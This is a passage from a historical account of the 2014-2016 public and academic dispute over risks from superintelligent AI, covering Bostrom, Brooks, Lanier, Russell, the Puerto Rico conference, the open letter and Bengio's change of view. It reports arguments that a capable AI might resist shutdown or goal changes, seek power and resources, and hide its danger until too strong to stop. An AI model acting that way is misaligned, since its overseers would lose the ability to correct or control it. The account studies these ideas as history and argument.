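Forecasts changed little at first, then moved earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2058, and that a comparable group surveyed in 2019 gave 2060. AI Impacts records a median of 2060 in a similar survey in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the median expert on its panel saw an 80 per cent chance that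 most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and in that case expected it in 2050. The institute's definition is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because a machine has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In July 2026, the forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting website whose users need not be experts, was October 2032.

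## The dispute of 2014 and 2015, in public and inside one deep learning laboratory

In 2014 newspapers began covering the danger of superintelligent machines. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned about it, Nick Bostrom published a book on it, and several well-known researchers urged calm. In January 2015 people from both camps signed the same open letter calling for research on making AI safe and useful, which they could do without agreeing about the danger.

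### Hawking's article and Bostrom's book

In the film *Transcendence*, released in April 2014, a dying scientist copies his mind into a computer and becomes alarmingly powerful. Stephen Hawking, a Cambridge physicist, used the film to introduce an article he wrote that month with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics. The headline of the newspaper version, in The Independent, named only Hawking, but Russell was the one AI researcher among the four. He had raised the subject on a panel at IJCAI in 2013.

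They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. No physical law prevents particles from computing better than those in a human brain, and a machine that did so could keep improving its own design, as I. J. Good had realised. This shows that superintelligence is possible but not when it might come. They cited self-driving cars, Watson, voice assistants and an "IT arms race" with unprecedented investment as evidence of rapid progress. In the short term, they wrote, the effects of AI depend on who controls it, and in the long term "on whether it can be controlled at all".

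The four scientists also imagined aliens sending word that they would arrive in a few decades. People would not simply promise to leave the lights on, but the scientists thought the world was treating AI in roughly this way, since little serious research on the problem went on outside a few non-profit institutes. The comparison took the arrival date as given, but the critics disputed whether human-level AI was a few decades away.

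In *Superintelligence*, published that July, Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence and its goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, however trivial. But most goals would lead it to seek resources, become more intelligent and prevent anyone from changing its goal, because these steps usually help a machine achieve whatever goal it has. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would do best by turning everything available into computers and removing anyone who might interfere. Such a machine could behave well while it was weak and act only when it was too strong to stop, so tests might not reveal the danger. Bostrom concluded that people have to solve the problem of control before they build a superintelligence, because they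 may not get a second attempt.

Bostrom's argument is weaker if machines improve slowly, since people could then correct mistakes along the way, or if the machines' goals are limited and not pursued to extremes. He discussed both possibilities at length, but most people learned of his ideas from simplified accounts in the press.

Many of them heard about the book from Musk. In August he recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon." A comment that appeared briefly under his name on the website Edge in November warned of a risk that something seriously dangerous would happen within five years, or ten at most. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* reports.

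Musk's dates were much earlier than those of the people whose arguments he was repeating. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote MIRI's article, said that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most cited AI researchers did. Criticism of short timetables therefore applied to Musk but not to Bostrom's book, which Musk had recommended.

### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks answered the warnings on 10 November in an essay on the website of his company, Rethink Robotics. The essay is also available on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks advised readers to "relax" and "chill", and thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

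He argued that people had seen real progress in one part of AI and mistaken it for progress in the whole field. Deep learning could teach a machine to tell whether a picture showed a cat, but the machine did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It could not explain how it reached its answer or work out what would follow if the answer were wrong, and it did not want anything. A machine that set out to harm people would need all of this, as well as hands or tools better than ours and enough understanding of people to outwit them.

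His example was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by his previous company, which he thought might have more will of its own than any other robot. It started on schedule, steered around furniture that had been moved, and avoided falling down stairs. When it detected dirt rattling in its suction system, it circled the spot until the noise died down. But it did not know that houses or people existed, and it treated a person like any other obstacle, whereas even a sheep knows that people are different.

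Brooks did not expect faster computers to close this gap. People had built winged aircraft for more than a century, but researchers at MIT had only recently made one land on a branch, as birds do constantly, and they did it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had tried to write common sense down, encoding millions of facts in logic over twenty years, but it had not given any machine even a simple understanding of the world.

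Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made. Brooks took this to mean that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

This is the critics' best argument, because they started from what machines could do and asked how anyone would get from there to a machine that understands the world. Pointing to a faster computer does not answer that question. But if nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive, Brooks had no good grounds for predicting that it would take centuries. His strongest example is also out of date. Deep networks trained on large amounts of text can now explain how cats, dogs and salamanders differ, which suggests that he was describing the systems of 2014 and not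 a permanent limit of the method.

He also wrote mostly about evil machines, whereas Bostrom's machine could be dangerous with only a badly chosen goal and the ability to pursue it. Part of the objection still applies to Bostrom, because a machine whose only goal was to compute digits of pi would have to understand people well enough to outwit them.

Brooks returned to the subject in an essay for Edge, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015). He argued that because a person who does one task well can usually do related ones, people assume the same of a program, often wrongly. He also complained that people use "think" and "intelligence" to mean many different things.

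A writer for Motherboard thought Brooks was perhaps closer to the truth than Musk, but that both men were probably wrong and were ignoring harm that was already close. The writer pointed out that Rethink's robot Baxter could put poorly paid workers out of work. Brooks had presented robots in homes, shops and factories purely as a benefit.

### Lanier and the discussion on Edge

Four days after Brooks's essay, Edge published a talk by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician who had worked on face recognition. In *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), he objected to the story that programmers were creating a new form of life that would surpass and replace humanity, though he did not dispute that the algorithms were useful. He thought this story repeated old religious ideas, with the singularity as the end of days and a superintelligence as a god to fear.

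Lanier believed the story did practical harm, and his main example was machine translation. Programs translated new text by matching it against a huge number of human translations, and they needed fresh examples every day because language and news kept changing. Companies presented the result as the work of an intelligent machine. This hid the contribution of millions of translators, who received nothing for it while their earnings fell. He compared this to telling labourers that they were building a pyramid for a god when they were building it for an elite.

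He also asked his audience to imagine cheap printed drones that fly around killing people. He argued that it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent them, because the drones themselves were the danger. In his view, society had to control drones, and talk of rogue AI distracted people from that uncomfortable political task.

This is sensible for drones, since a rule that keeps them out of circulation helps whoever might have launched them. It works less well against a machine that could invent new weapons or persuade people to build them, because nobody could write rules for all those weapons in advance. MIRI's simpler version of the objection was that humans rule the planet because of their intelligence, not their hands.

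Lanier had a better reply to people who inferred from rapid progress that AGI was near. He said that if you do not know how far away your destination is or what lies in between, you cannot conclude that you will arrive soon just because you are accelerating.

Edge lists 18 people who commented on his talk, including Brooks and Russell. The physicist Lee Smolin complained that those who worried about AI seemed to rely only on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why an intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. He thought people were projecting the psychology of aggressive males onto machines, and that being intelligent is different from wanting something. MIRI was pleased by this last point, because Bostrom also held that intelligence and goals are independent. But Pinker took it to mean that machines would not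 seek power, while Bostrom had argued that they might seek it as a means to something else.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, said that as far as he could tell no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. MIRI mentioned Knight Capital, a trading firm that its own automated system nearly bankrupted in 2012 before anyone could react. The case showed that software can cause serious damage without malice, though the system was nowhere near an AGI. Pamela McCorduck, the historian who had noticed that people kept moving the standard for intelligence, was less dismissive than others on Edge. She agreed with Bostrom that the dangers were as real as the benefits.

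Russell's comment addressed Brooks's timetable and the claim that only an evil machine could be dangerous. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's denial can prove wrong within hours, though experts have been right about many other things they called impossible.

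Russell then restated Bostrom's concern in engineering terms. If a machine controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values when doing so helps the objective even slightly. For example, a program told to keep a house at 20 degrees as cheaply as possible might seal every vent, because nobody had included fresh air in the objective. Russell's argument does not depend on consciousness, hatred or a robot army. But it does not show that a machine would become powerful enough for such a mistake to be catastrophic.

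### The meeting in Puerto Rico

The people arguing on Edge mostly did not address one another's points. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, wanted them to meet and held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) says in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that the institute and Tallinn paid for it.

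The organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). These precautions made sense because researchers feared looking foolish on the subject, but they left outsiders with little record of the discussion. The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* lists Musk, Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich and DeepMind's three founders among the attendees. The attendee biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had organised Hofstadter's alarming talk at Google. Bostrom spoke about research on the safety of superintelligence, and Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher, about automation and jobs.

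Most of the AI researchers there guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*. An institute concerned with AI's risks had invited them to discuss the technology's future, so their guesses reflect opinion at the meeting more than in the field.

### What people signed

The institute published its open letter within days. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had helped to found, reported in its note *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. The signatories included Eliezer Yudkowsky and, from Google, Norvig and Laurent Orseau, who had presented the Simpleton Gambit at the 2011 AGI conference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter* also lists Horvitz, Selman, the founders of Vicarious and the three best-known deep learning researchers, Geoffrey Hinton,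 Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. A reader of the LessWrong post *Research priorities for artificial intelligence* was impressed that the organisers had got all three.

The letter's signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to gain its benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". They did not mention superintelligence or extinction and gave no dates, so someone who thought Bostrom was wrong about nearly everything could sign without contradicting himself. LeCun thought the public overestimated the risk, but he could still want reliable software.

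The attached list of research priorities was more specific. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), begins with jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and the law on driverless cars. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. A researcher worried only about near-term problems would find plenty in it to support.

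Russell and colleagues divided the technical work into four parts. Verification asks whether engineers built the system right, validity whether they built the right system, security whether outsiders can manipulate it, and control whether people can fix it once it is running. The difference between the first two is easiest to see in the form of a proof. A verified system comes with a theorem:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

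The system can be harmful even if the theorem is true, because the real world may not satisfy the assumption φ, or the requirement ψ may not be what people wanted. The researchers gave the example of a robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Even when mathematicians can prove that a program meets a requirement, they cannot prove that the requirement captures what people mean by good behaviour.

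The long-term part of the list restates much of Bostrom's problem in milder language. A machine trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it could not finish. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people stop or change them. They also wanted ways to contain a dangerous program and to verify one that rewrites itself. They suggested that machines could infer what people want by watching their behaviour, instead of relying on a written goal. Russell had worked on this method in 2000 with Andrew Ng, who by 2015 was comparing worries about hostile AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars.

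"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that some safety research was worthwhile if the chance of building AI that surpassed people at most mental tasks was more than negligible, just as home insurance is worthwhile even though most houses never burn down. It noted that researchers disagreed widely about the chance but suggested that few would confidently call it negligible. This is a good case for a modest research programme, but not for making safety the field's first priority, which would depend heavily on how large the chance was.

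The final version reports more than 8,000 signatures and rejects the label "anti-AI". The press had sometimes missed the careful wording. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, for example, introduced the letter as a response to concerns about AI developing beyond human control. A few days after the letter appeared, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, which made it easier to see the whole effort as his.

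A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone feared catastrophe, and better evidence that eminent researchers no longer minded being listed alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Getting them to agree to that would have been harder in 2009.

### Selman's explanation

Bart Selman had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel that saw little urgency. In his slides for the Puerto Rico meeting, he reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

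The main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years researchers had written programs that could reason, search and plan if given a description of their surroundings, but no system could reliably provide one. Selman said that even Stanley, the driverless car that won the desert race in 2005, had driven "blind". Once machines could recognise objects and speech, engineers could use all the older methods on real-world input. One of Selman's examples was RoboBrain, a project to build a shared store of knowledge for household robots. The robots learned to recognise what a person was doing from video, anticipated the person's next move and planned sequences of hundreds of actions.

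Brooks had looked at the same problem two months earlier and seen little progress. He and Selman differed partly because they judged progress by different things. Selman was impressed that a machine could now name objects correctly, while Brooks was struck that it had almost no other information about them. Both could be right about the machines of the time, but they disagreed over whether combining the existing parts would be enough. Selman thought it would transform AI, but he presented this only as a hypothesis.

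Selman also argued that the advance supported what he called the hardware hypothesis, because neural networks had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. This is a direct reply to Brooks's story about the aircraft and the branch, since more computing power had made an old method work. Selman added that the field had not predicted this, which is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of slow progress as well as fast progress.

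The other change was that Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing on a scale "never seen before in our field". The companies mainly wanted better products, but their money paid for more researchers and larger computers, and it brought new methods into use sooner.

Selman did not think the matter was settled. He said machines still lacked common sense, and borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that "it" refers to the table, although grammatically it could also refer to the ball.

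Researchers also disagreed about what to do. Selman thought they might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, and that July many of them signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Restricting the underlying methods would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed autonomy. The biologists of 1975, by contrast, had faced an immediate hazard that they could contain in a laboratory. Selman preferred safeguards inside the software, such as proven limits on what a system could do or a second program to monitor the first.

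### Bengio's laboratory in Montreal

Deep learning researchers had done more than anyone to change Selman's mind, but they were not necessarily worried themselves. In 2026, David Krueger, who studied with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and later became an AI safety researcher, described the atmosphere there. A neuroscience professor had told him about deep networks in 2009 but said they didn't work. Late in 2012 he learned from Hinton's online course that they did, and his guess at how long human-level AI would take fell from a century to a couple of decades.

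When Krueger started his master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, he expected that the experts either had good reasons not to fear extinction, looked forward to machines replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. He found that most had not thought about it, though a few did welcome replacement. One evening over drinks, a colleague asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and he remembers everyone looking at him as if he were crazy.

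The subject came up much more often after *Superintelligence*. Krueger recalls that nearly all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation, and that many dismissed the book as philosophy. People in Krueger's circle also discounted Russell because they saw him as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-programmed methods that machine learning had overtaken. This was a poor reason to ignore his argument, which applied to any machine that pursues the wrong objective, however it learned to do so.

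According to Krueger, Bengio said people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio also argued that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. The comparison shows that size alone does not produce intelligence, which is a fair reply to someone who expects a big enough computer to become intelligent on its own, but it does not address a machine whose designers are deliberately trying to make it more capable.

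Early in 2015 Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the concerns. He sent the programme to his group's mailing list, together with an article that Krueger remembers as critical of the open letter. Bengio had signed the letter, but he could support its call for research on reliable AI and still object when newspapers presented it as a warning about killer machines.

Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He thought the research priorities conveyed too little urgency, probably on purpose, to gain wider support. He pointed his colleagues to the passages on machines that resist being switched off, and wrote that nobody had yet solved even the simple-sounding problem of designing a shutdown button for an intelligent agent. He also wanted political change, because competing companies and countries would use powerful AI for its immediate benefits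 whatever the long-term risk. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them by Krueger and 11 by Bengio.

This is the account of one participant, Krueger, who has spent years trying to persuade researchers that he was right. He reproduces an email that he says he sent at the time, which is better evidence than his memory of the conversations. The email mentions Musk's $10 million, which fits the date he gives. But he does not reproduce Bengio's 11 replies, which might make Bengio's position look more thoughtful than the remarks about science fiction and whales do. By replying that many times, Bengio also showed that he was willing to argue the point with a student at length.

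Krueger says that Bengio soon came to think the concern was valid and that a few people should work on it, but that other problems were more pressing. Bengio later became one of the most prominent people warning about the danger. Other researchers became more polite about the concern. By about 2016, if Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision.

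### The reception of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced the new non-profit laboratory on 11 December 2015, as a leading machine learning conference was ending in Montreal. Musk and the investor Sam Altman were its co-chairs, and donors had pledged $1 billion. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good or enormous damage, and that it was hard to predict when it would come. Musk later traced the project to his quarrel with Larry Page.

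Researchers took OpenAI seriously enough to join it. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people behind the 2012 ImageNet result, left Google to direct its research. Bengio agreed to be an adviser, although he had been telling his students not to worry about superintelligence. OpenAI's promise to publish its work and share its benefits appealed to academics who disliked seeing so much of their field move into a few companies.

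Altman remembers a colder reception. He said in 2023 that people had thought OpenAI's founders were insane to talk about AGI, and that an eminent scientist at a large company's laboratory had privately told reporters that OpenAI's people were not very good. His account may be exaggerated, since he did not name the scientist and founders often say that nobody believed in them. OpenAI's announcement also used the term "human-level AI" rather than "AGI". But LeCun and Ng were saying publicly that such machines were a long way off, so some private ridicule is easy to believe.

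Some of the people most worried about AI, by contrast, objected to the plan to share the results because they took the goal seriously. Bostrom told *Wired* in 2016 that it would be unwise to give everyone a button that could do bad things to the world.

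## Why the concern was called science fiction

David Krueger remembers Yoshua Bengio saying that people who worried about superintelligence read too much science fiction. Many AI researchers of the early 2010s would have agreed. Some saw no route to AGI, some were tired of broken promises or of Ray Kurzweil, and some had hardly thought about it. They usually had better reasons for expecting AGI to arrive late than for not studying its dangers.

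### The technical case against a near singularity

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published an essay in MIT Technology Review, "The Singularity Isn't Near". The title was a reply to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* notes that the essay appeared just before that year's Singularity Summit in New York. Allen was not hostile to the subject. He had founded an institute to map the brain and later paid for the AI institute that Oren Etzioni ran.

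Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch.

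They thought the first route would take far too long because of what they called the complexity brake. In the central passage, which the economist Arnold Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has refined each structure in the brain separately, and scientists find more variation the closer they look. Understanding the brain was therefore "getting harder as we learn more".

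Such a brake would slow the progress Kurzweil forecast. Suppose that scientists' tools double in power every two years, but each discovery about the brain takes twice as much work as the one before. Discoveries then arrive once every two years, even though the tools improve exponentially. If each discovery takes three times as much work as the last, they arrive about every three years.

Allen and Greaves thought that duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem. A map of the brain would not explain how its parts work together, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't show an engineer how the parts work together in flight. They also saw little hope in existing AI, which was good at narrow tasks and useless outside them. For example, a medical program with detailed knowledge of the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

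This was a good reason to doubt a timetable that depended on neuroscience. But the extracts in *Existential risk from AI* show that the argument relied heavily on the assumption that nobody could create the software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". A deep network finds its own representations in the data, and its makers may understand very little of what it has learned. Bengio points out in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that the principles of learning are much simpler than the billions or trillions of parameters in a trained network. The ImageNet result came a year after the essay. Allen and Greaves may still be right about 2045, but researchers have got much further without understanding the brain than the essay led readers to expect.

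The other leading statement of the sceptical case was more dismissive. In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers, devoted an issue to the singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor described the movement as a creed and repeated its nickname, "the rapture of the geeks". The editor asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's belief that some people then alive would live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong."

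The editor nevertheless conceded that AGI was possible. The brain was a very powerful and very odd computer, and most mathematical philosophers had concluded that a machine could re-create everything the brain does, including consciousness. Rodney Brooks and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who all wrote for the issue, were confident that machines would one day be conscious. They doubted that anyone would learn to copy a human mind into a computer in time to save people alive in 2008. The editor suspected that believers had picked a date about 25 years away because they were afraid of dying and a conscious computer in 400 years would be no comfort to them.

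This may fairly describe some of Kurzweil's followers, but it does not explain I. J. Good's argument, which included no promise of eternal life, or the forecast of Shane Legg, who thought that AGI might arrive by 2028 and might kill everyone. The introduction mentions danger in one sentence, about science fiction writers who imagine machines preying on people.

Gizmodo ended by quoting Vernor Vinge's description of a "hard takeoff", in which a research group's experiment finally works and the result transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and partly on the rise of early humans, who could change their surroundings far faster than other animals. The worm is weak evidence, because it copied itself quickly without becoming any more capable.

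IEEE Spectrum returned to the subject in 2017 with a special issue on the benefits of building an artificial brain. Crowder (2017) reports that the magazine asked the chief architect of IBM's Watson and the founder of a transhumanist movement the same questions. One expert expected computers to match the brain by 2029, while another thought it would take "maybe many hundred years". The magazine no longer treated the question as a joke, though engineers still disagreed as widely as the AAAI panel had.

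The AAAI panel was cautious in 2009 because there was no working path to AGI, and no existing project looked likely to produce a machine that could improve itself. This does not explain why the Google engineers who met Douglas Hofstadter in 2014 were calm, since several of them thought deep learning would lead to human-level AI within thirty years and still found his fear puzzling.

### Old promises and safe careers

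AI had a long record of bad forecasts. In 1958, as Markoff (2016) recalls, The New York Times reported that the US Navy planned to build a "thinking machine" based on Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks in about a year, at a cost of about $100,000. Forecasts of accelerating progress were even older. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal mining, applied it to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

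Yann LeCun had this kind of history in mind when he warned about hype, as did Nils Nilsson's colleagues who worried about respectability. But the younger researchers in Bengio's laboratory had entered the field as deep learning was taking off and did not remember an AI winter. Fear of hype is also an odd reason to dismiss a danger, because researchers can warn about AGI without promising it to investors. They may have confused warnings with promises because both imply that AGI can be built.

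Some of the silence came from concern about careers. IBM's computer scientists preferred small projects that reliably produced papers, and AGI researchers left the term "AGI" out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. One person Alexander Kruel approached would have said more in a bar than in public. Several of those who did speak freely, such as Nilsson, Hofstadter and Stuart Russell, had secure reputations.

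Yann LeCun, Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng could have said almost anything about AGI without damaging their careers, yet they played down the danger. Career pressure therefore better explains why some researchers avoided the subject than why others publicly dismissed it.

### Kurzweil, outsiders and films

The Singularity Summit of October 2009 drew more than 800 people to New York, at $498 for a weekend ticket. Covering it for Forbes, Myers (2009) called the speakers "tech soothsayers" and introduced the philosopher David Chalmers as an adviser to the *Matrix* films. A researcher who knew the subject only from articles like this could easily have taken it for a mixture of prophecy and science fiction. Eric Horvitz had compared such ideas to religion that summer, and he and Bart Selman attributed fears about AI mainly to lay people, futurists and novelists.

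But the idea of the singularity had never been confined to outsiders. Fisher and Severini trace the term "singularity" to a remark by John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, which a colleague published in 1958. A blog post, *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), lists Justin Rattner, the chief technology officer of Intel, then the world's largest chip maker, among the speakers at that October's Summit. The writer came away convinced that people could no longer dismiss the singularity as irrelevant or implausible, but many continued to do so for years.

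Besides advising a film, Chalmers published a long philosophical analysis of the singularity in 2010, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to replies. In his introduction to them, Awret notes that Chalmers complained that academics had neglected the subject and named a few exceptions. The contributors included the philosopher Daniel Dennett and several AI researchers, among them Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Drew McDermott and Murray Shanahan. These researchers were willing to discuss the singularity when a respected philosopher presented it as an argument, whether or not they accepted it.

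Films mainly influenced how people described the concern. The press liked to illustrate it with killer robots, and sceptics often responded to that image. Brooks wrote about malevolent machines, Ng about machines turning evil, and Steven Pinker about robots that wanted to depose their masters. Nick Bostrom and Russell were instead worried about a machine that had the wrong goal and no feelings about people.

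This explanation does not fit Hofstadter, because he was frightened by a chess program and an imitation of Chopin's music. It also does not fit Carl Shulman's 2011 talk at Google, in which he calculated when a machine would do better to accept a bargain than to fight. Someone who had listened to either man could still have thought he was wrong, but would have had little reason to mention films.

### Boundary-work

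In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists separate science from non-science in practice, rather than the philosophers' question of what makes something scientific. He used the term "boundary-work" for attributing selected qualities to science in order to exclude others from it. Scientists who succeed at this gain authority and career opportunities, and they protect their research from political interference.

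His main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who gave public lectures in London. When Tyndall argued against the Church, he described science as practical and based on observed facts. But many people thought engineers had created the Industrial Revolution without much help from scientists. To set science apart from engineering, Tyndall called science theoretical and said it was as valuable for its own sake as Homer's *Iliad*.

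Gieryn also describes how anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh excluded the phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. The anatomists accused them of having a religious mission, of holding theories too vague to test, and of appealing to the public when experts disagreed. Edinburgh University then refused its chair of logic to George Combe, the leading phrenologist, and he could not get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

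AI researchers and journalists made similar complaints about the singularity. Horvitz compared it with religion, and IEEE Spectrum's editor objected to "specious reasoning" about it. Some of the sceptics also resembled Tyndall in describing their own field in two ways. The AAAI panel wanted to tell the public how much AI could improve their lives, while its chairs noted that AI scientists found progress somewhat disappointing. Ng said that AI would displace workers in all kinds of fields, and also that it was basic compared with human intelligence. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of dishonesty, because science is both practical and theoretical, and the AI researchers may also have been right on both counts.

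The AGI community also set itself apart from mainstream AI. Brooks complains that a few small groups had adopted the name AGI for this purpose, each claiming that it alone was interested in human-level intelligence. Ben Goertzel's first title for his book, "Real AI", would have made the distinction even more bluntly.

The concept helps to explain why sceptics spent so much time on the believers' hopes and motives, and why the AAAI panel's interim report did not mention Good. It does not settle who was right. Edinburgh's anatomists had reputations to protect, but they were also correct that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. But some of the phrenologists' ideas about the brain later became accepted science, so scientists can be right to reject a movement and still lose some good ideas by doing so.

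Boundary-work also applies only to people who want to draw a boundary, so it explains little about the engineers who looked embarrassed by Hofstadter's fear or the students in Montreal who had never considered what would happen after superhuman AI.

### Nothing to work on, and products to sell

Ng and Legg disagreed about the danger, but both doubted that anyone could yet do much useful work on it. Bengio also remembers that it seemed hard to design safety mechanisms for human-level AI, because he expected it to use methods quite unlike those of the time.

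The AAAI panel complicates the claim that researchers dismissed the concern because it lacked a research programme, since its members had asked for technical research in 2009. By 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring were studying agents that rewrite their own code. But the available problems were scattered, and few people knew about them. When Russell and his colleagues listed research problems in 2015, thousands of people signed the accompanying letter, including many who doubted that catastrophe was likely. That response is good evidence that the lack of a research programme had been holding some of them back, though the letter's mild wording also encouraged people to sign.

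Company interests explain less of the dismissal. Academics were dismissing AGI before the companies spent much money on deep learning, as the Dartmouth vote of 2006 shows. Ng was willing to say that products like his employer's would cause mass unemployment, a prediction unlikely to help the company's image. Still, DeepMind's founders sounded calmer about AGI after they sold their company to Google, and one researcher told Kruel that his new employer's policies prevented him from taking part.

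People have also attributed warnings about AI to commercial motives. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that some of those warning about AI were "self-interested opportunists", meaning executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. If a company's interests can explain both its reassurances and its warnings, it takes evidence from inside the company to know which explanation to believe.

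### Bengio's explanation

In his essay of 12 August 2023 about his change of mind, Bengio wrote that he had entered research in 1986 to understand the principles of intelligence. For most of his career he did not think about harmful uses of his work, because it was academic and its results fell so far short of human abilities. As companies adopted deep learning, he thought more about its effects on society but focused on the benefits.

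In 2019 he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. He understood its argument about losing control of AI but did not absorb what it meant for his own career. He still expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away and thought society would get large benefits long before then. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and carried on with his own research, "somehow looking the other way".

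When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then showed progress in the deliberate reasoning he had been trying to add to deep learning, probably without any fundamental change in design. By August 2023, he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

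He also suspected that his earlier confidence had partly psychological causes. People want to believe that their work does good, and the thought that it may contribute to something terrible is painful, so they brush it aside or look for reassuring arguments. He did not claim to have escaped such biases, and he asked people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

This is Bengio's recollection, but it is easier to believe because it is unflattering to him. According to Krueger, Bengio had argued about these dangers with his own students in early 2015, so he had heard about them even if he did not reflect on them. The essay does not mention this exchange, although Bengio thanks Krueger, among others, at the end.

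The order of events also suggests that Bengio's technical reasons were more than excuses. He revised his forecast within months of seeing what the new systems could do, and only then began to read widely about AI safety. If he had only been protecting his self-image, he could have kept finding faults in ChatGPT.

Lack of thought better explains the views of Krueger's other colleagues, since he found that most of them had not considered the matter. Sergey Brin's admission that he had paid no attention to deep learning also supports this explanation. But it does not explain well the views of Brooks, who wrote long essays on the subject, or of Peter Norvig, whose textbook discussed loss of control and gave reasons for doubt.

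### Distant, or not worth studying

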